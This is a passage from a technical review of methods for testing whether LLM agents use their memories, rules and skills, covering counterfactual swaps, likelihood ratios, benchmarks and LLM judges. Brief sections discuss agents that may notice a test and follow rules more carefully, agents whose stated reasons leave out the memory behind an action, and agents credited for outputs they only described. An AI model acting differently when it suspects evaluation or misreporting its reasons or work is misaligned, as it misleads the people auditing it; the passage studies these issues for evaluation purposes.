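Instead of changing the text, researchers can keep it and change the task. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, tested 60 memories, each a record of one web page that an agent had visited. A model, gpt-oss-120b, answered questions with and without each memory, while four other pages stayed in its input both times. The effect of memory $m$ on task $t$ is

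$$\Delta U(m,t) = R(t \mid F \cup m) - R(t \mid F)$$

where $F$ is the four other pages and $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The researchers compared how much adding a memory raised accuracy on questions whose answer was in the memory and on similar questions whose answer was not. Both groups used the same 60 texts, so any general effect of adding these texts should roughly cancel out. Accuracy rose by 0.35 on the first group and 0.03 on the second. The difference within each memory averaged 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.46.

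Such a difference is expected when the text contains the answer, so the result mainly shows that the method can detect content dependence. It also shows how misleading individual results can be. When the researchers paired memories with randomly chosen questions, adding a memory turned 11.8% of wrong answers into right ones and 14.5% of right answers into wrong ones. A few of those memories contained useful information, but many of the changes probably came from having another page in the input. Moving a memory to a different position changed its label ("helped", "unchanged" or "hurt") in 10% of cases.

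Condensed lessons may have a weak effect because they leave out what the model needs, which was the main reason summaries failed in the study's tests. Full records raised accuracy by 0.32 more on the questions they should help with than on the matched ones, while for summaries of the same pages, the difference was only 0.06. Shortened versions raised accuracy by 0.32 on average when they still contained the answer and made no difference when they didn't.

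It is unclear how far this applies to rules, because the model answered each question in one step and the memories supplied facts. On two coding benchmarks, even the full records had no measurable effect.

An engineer could still use the same design to test the migration rule. If the rule only makes the agent more careful, the agent should also run more optional checks on changes that involve no migration. If the rule's content matters, most of the extra checks should be schema checks on migrations.

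### Sensitivity and specificity

Zhao and colleagues treat a change in behaviour after an alteration as evidence that the agent used its experience. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026) show why this can be wrong in *Beyond Success Rate*, a study of policies that control a robot from camera images and instructions. Unlike text agents, these policies have memories made of numbers rather than sentences.

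For each altered memory $X$, the researchers calculated the share of trials whose outcome changed in either direction:

$$\rho_X = \frac{b_X + c_X}{n}$$

Of the $n$ trials, $b_X$ succeeded with the original memory but failed with the altered one, and $c_X$ did the reverse. This measures sensitivity, meaning whether altering the memory changes anything. Specificity is whether changing the relevant fact matters more than an alteration that preserves it:

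$$\theta = \rho_{\text{different fact}} - \rho_{\text{same fact}}$$

One of the tasks was to remember a colour. Across 388 pairs of trials, exact repeats changed no outcomes. Changing the stored numbers by the smallest step the computer can represent changed 11.9% of outcomes. Replacing the memory with another of the same colour changed 13.1%, and replacing it with one of a different colour changed 14.2%. The policy was clearly sensitive to its memory, but the colour stored in it made hardly any difference. Averaged over two versions of the task, $\theta$ was 1.0 point, with a 90% interval from −2.3 to 4.4.

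Comparing only success rates would have missed most of these changes. In the version with three colours, the different-colour swap changed 31 of 193 outcomes, with 19 successes becoming failures and 12 failures becoming successes, so the success rate fell by only 3.6 percentage points.

The experiment does not prove that the robot never used the stored colour. The robot saw the colour again before it had to choose, and it succeeded only about as often as it would have by guessing. The swapped memories stayed available and unmodified at every decision in only 70% to 83% of trials. The tiny numerical change also went through an installation procedure that the exact repeats skipped, which may have caused some of the 11.9%.

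The same comparison can detect when a memory's content matters. Luo and colleagues also tested a simple program that reads stored records to decide which drawer holds an object. In 401 cases, the different-fact swap changed every decision, while the tiny change and the same-fact swap changed none.

Tiwari, Bhalla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?*, express the result as the share of a memory's benefit that survives a replacement:

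$$\text{recovery} = \frac{S(\text{replacement}) - S_0}{S(\text{correct}) - S_0}$$

In a study of video models, how much a memory's content appeared to matter depended on how different the replacement was. In a model that generates Minecraft scenes, a memory of the wrong place from the same journey preserved 94% of the benefit in image quality, while one from a different journey and landscape preserved 44%. A control that shares its setting with the original can therefore make the content look less important than it is.

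In the migration example, an unrelated rule produced 8 of the 18 extra checks, so the recovery is 44%. Recovery might be higher with an unrelated rule about the same database than with one about compressing images.

To measure specificity, the engineer could compare a paraphrase of the migration rule with a version that names a different check. If the agent uses the content, it should run the schema check about as often with the paraphrase as with the original, and less often with the altered version. The difference would probably be no more than about 18 runs in 100, because the agent usually runs the schema check even without the rule. It could be larger for a rule that contradicts the model's habits.

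## Rules that require what the agent would not do anyway

The migration rule is hard to test because the agent usually runs the schema check even without the rule. A rule is easier to test when it requires something the agent would rarely do otherwise, because seeing the agent do it even once can be strong evidence that the agent used the rule.

### How much one action shows

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another. Here it is the probability of a behaviour with the rule divided by its probability without the rule:

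$$LR = \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

The agent runs the schema check first with probability 0.90 when it has the rule and 0.72 when it doesn't, a ratio of 1.25. If an auditor starts out thinking the agent is equally likely to have the rule or not, then after seeing it run the check first, the auditor should put the odds that it had the rule at 1.25 to 1, a probability of about 56%.

Suppose the rule also tells the agent to use the option `--reverse`, which makes the check list tables in reverse order. The agent runs the check first with this option in 90% of runs with the rule and 1% of runs without it, a ratio of 90. One such run moves the auditor from even odds to about 99% confidence. With the original rule, the auditor would need about 20 conforming runs in a row to be as confident, since $1.25^{20} \approx 87$.

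The ratio also helps an engineer who knows the agent had the rule and wants to know whether it made a difference. Tian and Pearl's lower bound on the probability of necessity equals $1 - 1/LR$, which is 0.20 for the original rule and about 0.99 for the new one.

That 0.99 applies to the check and the `--reverse` option together. Without the rule, the agent would probably still have run the check but left out the option. The option is therefore strong evidence that the rule influenced the agent, but not that the agent would otherwise have skipped the check.

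Small values of $p_0$ are also hard to measure. If the agent used the option in one of 100 runs without the rule, the 95% interval for $p_0$ is about 0.03% to 5.4%. The ratio could then be as low as 17, which is still far above 1.25.

### Three ways to build a test

An engineer can reverse the rule's instruction, make it depend on an arbitrary detail, or keep the rule and change the situation.

| Design | Example | What it reveals about the instruction | What it reveals about the condition |
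|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the instruction | "If a change touches a migration, run the schema check after the tests" | Whether the order comes from the rule or from habit | Nothing, if every test involves a migration |
| Add an arbitrary detail | "Run the check before the tests if the migration's number is even, and after them if it is odd" | Whether the agent will use either order when told to | Whether the agent takes the number into account |
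| Change the situation | The original rule, with a change that only renames a button | Little, because the rule requires nothing here | Whether the agent applies the rule too widely |

An agent that always runs the check first would satisfy the even-or-odd rule in about half of cases, so the engineer needs to test both even and odd numbers. The changed situation also needs its own baseline. If the agent runs the check on 30 of 100 button changes with the rule, it could be acting out of habit or applying the rule too broadly. If it runs the check on only 5 of 100 without the rule, the rule is probably causing checks where it does not apply.

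Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*, tested something close to a reversed instruction on 300 logic puzzles. Their correct skill told models to apply each rule of a puzzle only forwards. The misleading version also permitted backward steps, such as inferring "every B is an A" from "every A is a B". The researchers built the puzzles so that one such step led to a wrong answer. GPT-5-mini solved nearly every puzzle without a skill, and the correct skill changed its accuracy by one percentage point. The misleading skill lowered its accuracy by 19 points, revealing an influence that the correct skill could not have shown.

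Most of the twelve models did about as well with the misleading skill as with the correct one. GPT-5.4-mini gained 52 points from the correct version and 50 from the misleading one, so it probably used the parts the two versions shared and didn't act on the misleading version's permission to take backward steps. Because that version permitted backward steps but didn't require them, a model could avoid them without disobeying. A reversed rule is a clearer test if it requires the unusual behaviour.

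### Three versions of each rule

Liu and colleagues applied these ideas more widely in ICLWorld, released in November 2026. It has 110 computer tasks and 50 tasks for a simulated robot. Each task comes with three versions of its rule, while the goal and starting situation stay the same. In one task, the agent has to mark the title of a revised document, and the versions require "[r8] Title", "Title [r8]" and "r8 - Title". An agent with a fixed habit can satisfy at most one of them. A program checks the final files, messages or object positions, so the agent gets no credit for merely stating the rule.

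The researchers also ran three of their six models without any rule, on 37 of the computer tasks and 17 of the robot tasks. None of the three completed any of the robot tasks. The table shows the results for the computer tasks.

| Model | Solved without the rule | Solved with the written rule | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 37 | 25 of 37 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 of 37 | 9 of 37 | 9 |
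| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3 of 37 | 8 of 37 | 2.7 |

This control did not include Claude Opus 5.5, so that model's 82% success on computer tasks has no matching figure without rules.

GLM-5.3-Flash has a low ratio even though it rarely succeeded without the rule, because it often failed with the rule too. The counts are also small. All six successes without a rule came from four tasks in which a sensible guess happened to match the rule. For example, when merging conflicting records, all three models kept the newer value of each field, as the rule required. Rewriting the rules for those four tasks would make the test stronger.

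In another experiment, the models learned the rules from video demonstrations. GPT-6 Astra solved 18 of the 37 computer tasks under version A, 18 under version B and 28 under version C, but only 14 under all three. It may have followed the rules on more than 14 tasks, since one failure for any reason excludes a task. The large difference between versions suggests that success with one arbitrary rule is a poor guide to success with another, even on the same task. The main results use only version C, where GPT-6 Astra did best, so its headline success rate of 76% on computer tasks may be too optimistic.

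Liu and colleagues think that the versions differ partly in how closely they match what a model would do anyway. When labelling the difficulty of programming problems, models followed rules based on the number of examples on the screen more often than a rule based on whether the problem's ID was odd or even. In the number puzzle 2048, they did much better with rules to maximise the score or the merged tiles than with a rule to keep the largest tile in a corner. The second example is less convincing because the corner rule is a well-known strategy, and it may just be harder to carry out.

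### Knowing a rule and carrying it out

Before each run, a separate copy of the agent answered a multiple-choice question about the rule. The answer never entered the run, so the question could not remind the agent of the rule. With video demonstrations, GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3% of the questions about computer rules correctly but succeeded in 57.7% of the matching runs. The gap was wider for robots. GLM-5.3-Flash answered every robot question correctly but completed 5.9% of the tasks.

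A failed task is weak evidence that the agent ignored the rule. ICLWorld gives partial credit for steps that satisfy the rule, and about 27% of GPT-6 Astra's failed computer runs earned some. In one robot task, the agent had to load four blocks into a box in a particular colour order. It started with the right block, could not get it to settle in its cell, and eventually gave up. Its choice of block is better evidence of whether it used the rule than the final state of the box.

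*LongPuzzleBench* (2026) found a similar gap with the ordinary rules of visual puzzles. A card explaining the rules raised the share of rules that agents could state correctly from 43% to 88%, but raised the share of levels they completed only from 50% to 60%. An agent may know that a screw needs an empty hole without foreseeing that filling the last hole will end the level. A test of a rule's effect that uses such a puzzle therefore also measures how well the agent plans.

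### Tracing a remembered value

Arbitrary facts can serve the same purpose as arbitrary rules. MERIT, the benchmark in *When Does Memory Help?* (July 2026), plants a fact in one session and tests whether the agent uses it in a later one. For example, a customer might agree on a refund amount with a support agent and tell it not to issue the refund yet. In the later session, the agent has to issue the refund and can get the amount only from its memory.

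The software checks that the amount does not appear in the new request and that the agent cannot find it with its tools. Without memory, gpt-4.1-mini solved none of the tasks that depended on an earlier fact. In early tests, some agents issued the refund during the first session, so the later session counted as a success. MERIT now counts only changes the agent makes during the session under test.

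To measure use, the software checks whether the remembered value appears in the arguments the agent passes to its tools. In the hardest tasks, the fact changes between sessions and the agent needs the latest value. In these tasks, gpt-4.1-mini acted on the correct value in only 30 of 55 cases after retrieving it.

The paper calls the other 25 cases ignored memories, but this is partly misleading. The retrieval system often supplied the old value as well as the new one, and the agent sometimes chose the old one. An agent that refunds the old amount has still used its memory. Conflicting memories can also divert a run over many steps, which can't be seen from the final value alone. With a memory system that rewrote its summary after each session, and so tended to keep only the latest value, the agent succeeded on 70% to 100% of these tasks, depending on the domain.

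The count of 30 may also be slightly low. A person reviewed 100 of the software's judgements and disagreed with seven. In all seven, the software had missed a use of the value, typically because the agent had reformatted it.

An unusual refund amount in a tool call is nearly conclusive evidence of where the agent got it. As with `--reverse`, it is much weaker evidence of why the agent issued a refund at all, since the new request may already have asked for one.

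### When the condition no longer holds

The tests so far mainly concern what an agent does when a rule or fact applies. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *MemHarness*, built situations in which a memory stops applying. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to adapt retrieved advice to the current situation or reject it before acting. Then they collected 1,000 situations from simulated household chores and 1,000 from a simulated online shop, each with a memory that was supposed to fit, and had GPT-5.1 make the smallest factual change to each situation that would make the memory inapplicable.

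One memory advised looking on countertops and other open surfaces after failing to find a mug in the drawers. The model accepted this advice in the original situation, where drawer 5 was empty, but rejected it when the situation was edited so that the drawer contained a mug. In the shop, a memory recommended buying a product once it met all the requirements. The edit raised the price of a T-shirt from $19.99 to $59.99, above the customer's limit of $50.

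The table shows what the model did with the memories, in percent.

| Situation | Kept unchanged | Adapted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household, original | 46.0 | 53.4 | 0.6 |
| Household, edited | 37.3 | 56.3 | 6.4 |
| Shop, original | 0.0 | 27.9 | 72.1 |
| Shop, edited | 0.0 | 21.2 | 78.8 |

The model responded only slightly to the edits. It kept unchanged 37.3% of the household memories that the edits were meant to make useless. Some edits may have failed to do this, and some of the adapted advice may have been right for the new situation. In the shop, the model rejected 72.1% of the memories that supposedly applied, so a rejection there is weak evidence that it noticed the edit.

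Another comparison somewhat supports the claim that the model checks whether a memory fits. Each memory came with a description of the situation that produced it. When Wu and colleagues replaced this description with one from an unrelated memory, the rejection rate rose from 8.7% to 13.3% in the household tasks and from 56.0% to 63.3% in the shop.

The test with edited situations scored only the rewritten advice, so it can't show whether an agent would have bought the $59.99 T-shirt. For the migration rule, an engineer should let the run continue and record whether the agent runs the check.

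Applying a rule too widely can do harm. According to *When Not to Imitate* (2026), skills distilled from successful runs can mislead an agent when a new task resembles an old one but needs a different tool. On such tasks, step-by-step skills increased the model's preference for the wrong tool by 47% compared with no memory. These agents were following their stored skills, and a test using only tasks that suited those skills would have made this look like a strength.

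A skill can also contain conditions. *SLBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 86 coding cases built around preconditions, exceptions and similar relations between instructions. In one kind of failure, the agent makes a non-urgent change using a shortcut that the skill reserves for emergencies. Agents in Codex and Claude Code violated the tested relation in up to 70% of cases, depending on the setup. A checklist that stated the conditions explicitly reduced violations by 63% on the cases it targeted, which suggests that agents often overlook conditions rather than deliberately reject them.

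*Skill-Use* tested restraint at an earlier step, when the agent decides whether to open a skill. It used 53 tasks that overlapped a skill's topic but did not need its procedure. Among six models in Claude Code, those that followed relevant skills best tended to open irrelevant ones more often, though six models are too few to establish a general pattern. Opening a skill also doesn't mean misapplying it, since an agent may need to read the file to find out that it doesn't apply.

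### Do odd rules predict the use of ordinary ones?

An agent may follow an odd rule because it has no other way to know what the user wants, but it might still ignore an ordinary rule that seems to repeat what it already knows. The differences between ICLWorld's rule versions strengthen this objection, since whether an agent follows one arbitrary rule is a poor predictor of whether it follows another.

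One method is to select unusual requirements from real rules. *Skill-Use* takes its skills from public collections and keeps only requirements that a strong model would not meet from the task description and common practice alone. For example, a skill might require a web service to limit requests per user rather than per network address, at a particular threshold. This selects for a low $p_0$. The best combination of model and harness met about 64% of the requirements, weighted by importance, in runs where the agent opened the relevant skill.

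But the filter does not seem to bring $p_0$ close to zero for every agent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code opened the relevant skill in only 32% of runs. It met 59% of the requirements in those runs and 44% over all runs, which implies roughly 37% in the runs where it did not open the skill. That would make the ratio about 1.6, not much better than for the migration rule. This estimate is rough, partly because the tasks where the agent opened the skill may differ from those where it did not. Still, an engineer should measure $p_0$ for the agent under test instead of assuming it is low because a requirement looks unusual.

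Ordinary rules are not necessarily easier to apply. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on real rules for taxes, procurement, databases and other subjects. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of 11 models, scored 55.3% when it had to find the relevant rules in the original documents and 60.4% when it received them directly. The study had no condition without rules, so its results do not show how much the model used the supplied text and how much it relied on what it already knew about, say, tax law.

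Success with an odd rule therefore only partly answers the objection. It shows that the system can deliver a rule and that the agent can act on it, but an engineer still has to test the ordinary migration rule to measure its effect. Adding `--reverse` to the real rule is a useful compromise, though it may also make the rule more noticeable.

### Refusals and suspicion

An agent can also fail a test because it reads a bad rule carefully and declines to follow it. In one part of MERIT, Claude Opus 4.8 received full transcripts of earlier sessions but completed only 75% of the tasks with updated facts, while the three main models completed all of them. In some failures, it quoted the remembered refund amounts but declined to act, objecting that the changes could be traced "only to my own confirmation messages" and asking for a supervisor's approval. This may well be right for a support agent,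 since a dishonest customer could try to raise a refund in the same way.

Scoring refusals separately mostly solves this problem. Claude Opus 4.8 did not issue the refund, but it could not have quoted the amounts without its memory, so the memory clearly affected what it wrote. An agent also has less reason to refuse a harmless convention, such as where to put a revision number, than a rule that leads to a wrong answer or a suspicious payment.

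An odd rule might also alert the model to a test, which is harder to rule out. The model might then follow the rule more carefully than it would in ordinary work, which would raise $p_1$. Comparing runs with and without the rule would not remove this bias, because only the runs with the rule are affected. Claude Opus 4.8 seems to have suspected manipulation by a customer rather than a test, so its refusals are not an example of this.

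More plausible rules should make the agent less likely to suspect a test. A real team could require "[r8]" before a title, but it probably wouldn't want notifications with a lowercase first letter and capitals everywhere else, as one ICLWorld rule requires. An engineer could compare a strange rule with a plausible one that the agent would be equally unlikely to follow by chance. If the agent follows the strange rule much more often, it may suspect a test, or the strange rule may just be easier to notice. Following both equally often wouldn't rule out suspicion, because the agent may have suspected a test in both cases.

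## Checking one recorded trajectory against a rule

The tests described so far need extra runs, which an engineer can't always get. After a bad migration takes down a database, the main evidence may be the trajectory of the run that caused it. An alignment check examines whether the actions in a trajectory match a rule's conditions and instructions. It can show that the actions conformed to the rule, but showing that the agent acted because of the rule takes more evidence.

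### How an alignment check works

The checker first splits the rule into parts. The migration rule has a condition (a change touches a database migration), an instruction (run the schema check) and a timing requirement (before the tests). The checker then finds every point in the trajectory where the condition held and looks at what the agent did next. The table shows an invented run.

| Steps | What the agent did | Does the rule apply? | Result |
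|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | Edited a migration, ran the schema check, ran the tests | Yes | Conforms |
| 6–7 | Edited the migration again, ran the tests | Yes | Violates the rule |
| 8–9 | Renamed a button, ran the tests | No | Not scored |

The agent conformed in one of two applicable cases, a score of 50%. Counting the button change as a success would inflate the score to 67%. The score also depends on how the checker reads the rule. If "a change" means everything the agent does for one task, the rule applied only once, and the agent ran the check before its first tests, so it would score 100%. It is safer to settle such questions before looking at any runs.

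Splitting a whole skill into parts is harder, and the checker may miss some. *SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) generates a scoring guide for each task and then revises it using real runs. The first versions covered 71.6% of the key points in human references, and the revised versions covered 83.7%. An agent could skip a step that the guide leaves out and still get full marks.

### Keywords, separate requirements and reference paths

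The simplest way to look for the instructed action is to search for keywords. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize*, while training an agent that maintains user profiles. Their program marks part of a trajectory as compliant if it contains a keyword from the rule's instruction and the keywords from the condition appear earlier. It marks everything else as non-compliant, even if the condition never held. With the migration rule, it would count the button change as a violation. It would also count "I'll skip the schema check" as compliance if the agent had already mentioned the migration.

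The researchers chose this method to avoid extra language model calls during training, and they acknowledge that it is imperfect. They argue that an error that raised every rule's result equally would do little harm, because they use the results mainly to rank rules. But the errors are unlikely to be equal, because a rule with common keywords, such as "check", will match by accident more often than one with rare keywords.

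*Skill-Use* reduces the problem by searching only the structured fields that record the agent's tool calls, a restriction adopted after free-text searches matched filenames that agents had merely mentioned.

Many requirements are too complex for a text search. Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues (2026), in *SIGIL*, use a language model to judge each one separately. They chose 11 public skills for work in which following the procedure is part of being correct, such as privacy compliance and clinical reports. GPT-5 drafted a list of each skill's requirements and the order between them. Domain experts then corrected the drafts, asking which passage supported each requirement, whether it was mandatory, when it applied and what had to come before it. Finally, GPT-5 judged whether each run satisfied each requirement. The adherence score is

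$$SA = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{m \in V} s(m)$$

where $V$ is the set of requirements that apply to the task, and $s(m)$ is 1 if the run satisfied requirement $m$ and 0 if it did not.

A requirement still applies when an agent wrongly decides that its condition isn't met. One of the skills requires the agent to check that a vendor has the necessary privacy agreement before sending it patient data. An agent that skips the check because it wrongly decides the data are not about patients fails that requirement.

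A mistake in order can change the score a lot, depending on how the list is written. Suppose the rule requires the schema check before the tests, and an agent runs the tests first. If the list has two requirements, "run the schema check" and "run the tests", and both include the order, the agent scores 0 out of 2. If the order is a separate third requirement, the agent scores 2 out of 3. Two scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same list.

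A low score may also reflect a problem with the rule. *SkillAxe* (2026) extracts rules from a skill, weights them from 1 to 3 by severity, and uses a model to judge both how well the agent followed each rule and whether any failure came from poor guidance. An agent that skips an outdated schema check would score badly for adherence, but whoever maintains the rule would need to fix it.

The strictest method requires the run to take the same steps as a reference path, so it can reject a valid run. *From Events to Reasoning* (Lyu and Wang, 2026) reports an example from a system that applies explicit rules to structured facts, tested with its language model switched off. Of 48 cases, 42 passed a check of the answer and its supporting evidence, but only 40 also passed a check of the operations performed. In one of the two cases that passed the first check but failed the second, the system had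 completed a valid path but had also carried out other permitted operations, so the exact comparison rejected it.

One case isn't enough to tell how common such errors are, but they are probably more common with LLM agents, because their steps vary from run to run. For example, an agent that ran a code formatter between the schema check and the tests would fail an exact comparison even though it followed the migration rule.

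### What a match leaves open

Even a perfect conformity check can credit an agent with following rules it never read. In *Skill-Use*, Kimi-K2.6 running in Claude Code opened the relevant skill in only 34% of runs. The published averages imply that in the other runs it still met about 38% of the skill's positive requirements and respected about 64% of its prohibitions, weighted by importance. Prohibitions are especially easy to satisfy by accident, because an agent complies whenever its approach to the task doesn't involve the forbidden shortcut.

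Dantanarayana and colleagues found that agents given the skills as ordinary text scored between 26.2% and 54.0% on average. The four models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Opus 5. The study had no runs without the skills, so it does not show how much of this adherence the skills produced.

The same study also turned each skill into a program that performs the required steps in order and calls the model only for particular decisions. With programs compiled by Claude Opus 5, all four models scored 100%. A company that needs a reliable control might prefer such a program to a written rule. But the score does not show that the models follow rules, because the program controls when most of the steps happen.

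To argue from one trajectory that a rule guided the agent, an engineer has to exclude other explanations. The agent may already have known what the rule says, or it may have planned the action before it received the rule. The same instruction may also have appeared in another source, such as the project's README. In their study of memory in coding agents, Xu and colleagues used a method called MemUse to check the record for each of these explanations.

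### One delivery and its context

MemUse first records every request to the model, because a harness can insert memory into a request without saving it in its own history. For each entry that reaches the model, the method then assembles a record that Xu and colleagues call a "memory delivery in context". The record contains the task, the whole trajectory and the part of the entry that the model received, which may be less than the full text. It also contains everything else in the model's input at that moment, such as the text of a README if the agent had already opened it. Finally, it includes the credit window, the set of steps whose actions the entry can get credit for.

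Credit windows are necessary because memory systems repeat deliveries. In the study, 81% of the 109,059 deliveries repeated an earlier one that was still in the model's input. Without a way to divide the credit, one useful action could count many times.

A window opens when the model first receives an entry and closes when a later delivery of the same entry opens a new window, or when the run ends. A repeat delivery doesn't open a new window if it adds nothing to text the model can still see. Suppose the migration rule arrives at steps 2 and 4, the harness then deletes both copies, and the rule arrives again at step 10. The first delivery can get credit for actions in steps 2 to 9, and the last one for actions from step 10 onwards. If the agent runs the schema check at step 9 and the benefit appears only at step 12, the first delivery still gets the credit.

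Looking only at the agent's next action would miss much of the influence. Of the 714 entries that agents acted on, 52% first affected an action at least one step after they arrived, and 11% at least five steps after.

### The five signals

A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, searched and read the files of each run and gave every entry five ratings, which Xu and colleagues call signals.

| Signal | What the judge decides | Possible ratings |
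|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Whether the text applies to the task or the agent's current subgoal | Yes, no |
| Accuracy | Whether the evidence supports the entry's claim | Confirmed, unverified, contradicted |
| Novelty | Whether the agent's input already contained the information | New, settles an open question, redundant, undetermined |
| Influence | What the entry shaped within its credit window | Acted on, led the agent to a fuller version, only mentioned, none, undetermined |
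| Observed effect | What followed from the actions it shaped | Improved, no effect, harmed, undetermined |

The judge rates the observed effect only for entries that the agent acted on. Keeping the signals separate is useful because they often conflict. The evidence contradicted ten entries, yet acting on them helped, for example because testing a wrong fix revealed the real cause of a bug.

Influence comes closest to guidance. It depends mainly on whether the entry supplied a specific detail that no earlier source had given. In an example from the judge's instructions, the agent receives a memory entry at step 6 stating that the function `fetch()` needs a delay between retries. At step 7 the agent adds the delay without mentioning the entry. The rating depends on whether step 4 had already supplied that detail.

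| What the agent did at step 4 | Novelty | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Noted that the delay was missing and planned to add it | Redundant | None |
| Asked whether the retries needed a delay | Settles an open question | Undetermined |
| Printed the function's code | New | Acted on |

The first rating is persuasive because a plan made at step 4 cannot have come from text that arrived at step 6. The third is much less persuasive. The judge must credit the entry "even though a capable agent could have derived it". It compares the entry with other sources in the record, which does not include what the model learned in training.

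This is a serious problem for the migration rule, which was necessary in only 18 to 28 of the 90 conforming runs. The judge could credit the rule in all 90 if it treats the schema check as a specific instruction, or in almost none if it treats the check as routine, like running tests. The method works better for a rule that names an unusual script or option, since the model is unlikely to have produced that name without the rule.

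This check also works better when the agent receives the rule partway through a run. Mem0, one of the systems in the study, searches its memory before each task and puts the results in the agent's opening instructions. Of Mem0's 194 helpful entries, 147 came from these searches. The agent received them before taking any steps, so there was no earlier plan for the judge to find. The judge could still compare these entries with the task description.

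### Did the judge read enough?

A judge that skims a long run could easily report that an entry had no influence. Software therefore rejects the judge's answer if it has not read the required evidence, and seeing a step in search results does not count as reading it. To report no influence, the judge must read every step in the credit window. To credit an action, it must cite a step inside the window and read all the other sources that were in the model's input. To rate an effect, it must read from the start of the window to the end of the run.

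The judge assessed 15,271 groups of identical deliveries, and the software sent it back to read more in 949 of them. In 627 of these, it had reported limited use or none before reading the whole window. Of the 809 cases with a usable first answer, only 17 ended with a different rating for any signal after the extra reading. The judge may have already found the important evidence, or it may tend to stick with its first answer. The software's checks don't show which explanation is right, because they cover what the judge read and not whether the judge understood it.

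### What MemUse found

In the 8,000 runs, each of four configurations, drawn from three memory systems, attempted the same 500 software tasks four times. As described earlier, memory hardly changed the success rate. Judging by the ratings, this may be because most delivered entries were irrelevant and agents left many of the relevant ones unused. Depending on the configuration, 71.5% to 98.6% of the entries in an average delivery were irrelevant, and agents didn't use 51% to 80% of the relevant entries. Redundancy only partly explains this lack of use, because about half or more of the unused relevant entries contained something new.

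Agents acted on an entry 714 times, and the judge rated 421 of these uses as helpful, 16 as harmful and 64 as making no difference. It could not determine the effect of the other 213 (30%), so the true ratio of help to harm could be quite different.

A helpful entry usually didn't decide whether a run succeeded. Of the 383 runs with a helpful entry, 260 were on tasks that the agent without memory had solved in all four attempts. In 71 runs, an agent with memory succeeded on a task that the agent without memory had always failed, but only 6 of those runs contained a helpful entry. Chance probably explains many of the other 65, since even two sets of runs without memory differed on about 18 tasks in each direction.

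The judge also saw each task's reference solution, but not whether the run had passed. The solution could help it recognise a relevant or accurate entry. Xu and colleagues required evidence of influence and effect to come from the run itself, but a judge that has seen the solution may still too readily credit an entry that resembles it. Some of MemGovern's cards resembled the solution because they included advice taken from earlier attempts to fix the same bugs used in the test. Three such cards account for 7 of MemGovern's 84 helpful uses.

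The ratings do not measure what would have happened without the memory. A rating of "none" means the judge could not establish any influence, but the entry may still have had some. The judge in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) also receives a run of the same task without memory, and can conclude that there was no causal link.

### The agent's own explanation

Agents often say that they are following a rule. When a statement describes something the agent did, an engineer can check it against the record. If the agent writes that it ran the schema check, the record should contain the command. Model judges do not always make this comparison. During the development of *Skill-Use*, judges gave credit to agents that had described the required output but never produced it. The judge now sees only the finished file when a requirement concerns the output. Zhu and colleagues give a step no credit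 unless the trajectory contains visible evidence that the agent completed it.

A claim about why the agent acted is harder to verify. Lyu and Wang note that the reasoning a model generates may not reflect what determined its answer. MemUse nevertheless counts an entry as acted on if the agent explicitly credits it for an action. Suppose the agent wrote "following the stored rule" in all 90 runs where it had the migration rule and ran the check first. In at least 62 of those runs, it would have run the check without the rule. The statements might still be true in a weaker sense, since an agent can act on a rule it did not need. But they would not help an auditor identify the runs where the rule was necessary.

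An agent's failure to mention a rule when explaining its action is also weak evidence that the rule had no effect. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a user who asks why an agent acted and gets a fluent answer that leaves out the memory behind the action. The survey presents this as a scenario and does not measure how often it happens. Operators who trust such an answer might retrain the model when they only needed to isolate a bad memory entry.

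What the agent wrote before it saw the rule is often more useful than what it wrote afterwards. If it had already planned to run the schema check, the rule did not give it the idea. This holds even if the agent doesn't understand its own reasons.

An engineer can also use an agent's stated reason to choose which rule to remove in a new run. In the WebArena refund case described earlier, the agent cited a lesson and failed, but succeeded in a run without the lessons. The second run makes the agent's explanation much more credible, although a single pair of runs could differ by chance.

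### How reliable are model judges?

An LLM judge can give the same run different scores each time it scores it. *Skill-Use* measured this by having GPT-5.4 score the same 83 recorded runs three times. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between runs, was 0.60 for positive requirements and 0.47 for prohibitions. About half of the variation therefore came from the judge. A single run's score for positive requirements typically varied by about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

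Averaging over 100 tasks reduces an error of that size to about 0.01, which is small enough to compare most models. An auditor with only one trajectory can't average across tasks. Scoring that trajectory several times would reduce the random error, but not a mistake the judge makes every time.

People do not always agree either. When five people marked 100 requirements as satisfied, violated or not applicable, pairs of them agreed 86% of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts this figure for the agreement expected by chance:

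$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Observed agreement of $p_o = 0.86$ and the reported kappa of 0.65 imply chance agreement $p_e$ of about 0.60, so people achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement over chance. This is respectable agreement between people, but it doesn't measure how well they agree with the judge.

Xu and colleagues did not measure their judge's agreement with people either. In the SIGIL study, experts reviewed the list of requirements, but the paper reports no human check of GPT-5's verdicts on the runs. A judge may also lack information it needs. Cho and Park treat GPT-5.5's adherence labels only as diagnostic evidence because the model did not see the answer produced without skills.

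The choice of judge also matters. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) had three judge models rate the text of 145 skills and found that the scores depended on the judge. The models did not rate trajectories, so this result is only indirect evidence here.

When a judge is asked whether a rule influenced a trajectory, the greatest risk is that it mistakes resemblance for influence. For example, it may find a schema check in the trajectory and conclude that a rule about schema checks caused it. MemUse's instructions warn against this and specify that a shared topic is not enough to make an entry relevant. But neither Xu and colleagues nor Dantanarayana and colleagues report how often their judges find influence or adherence in runs where the agent never received the text.

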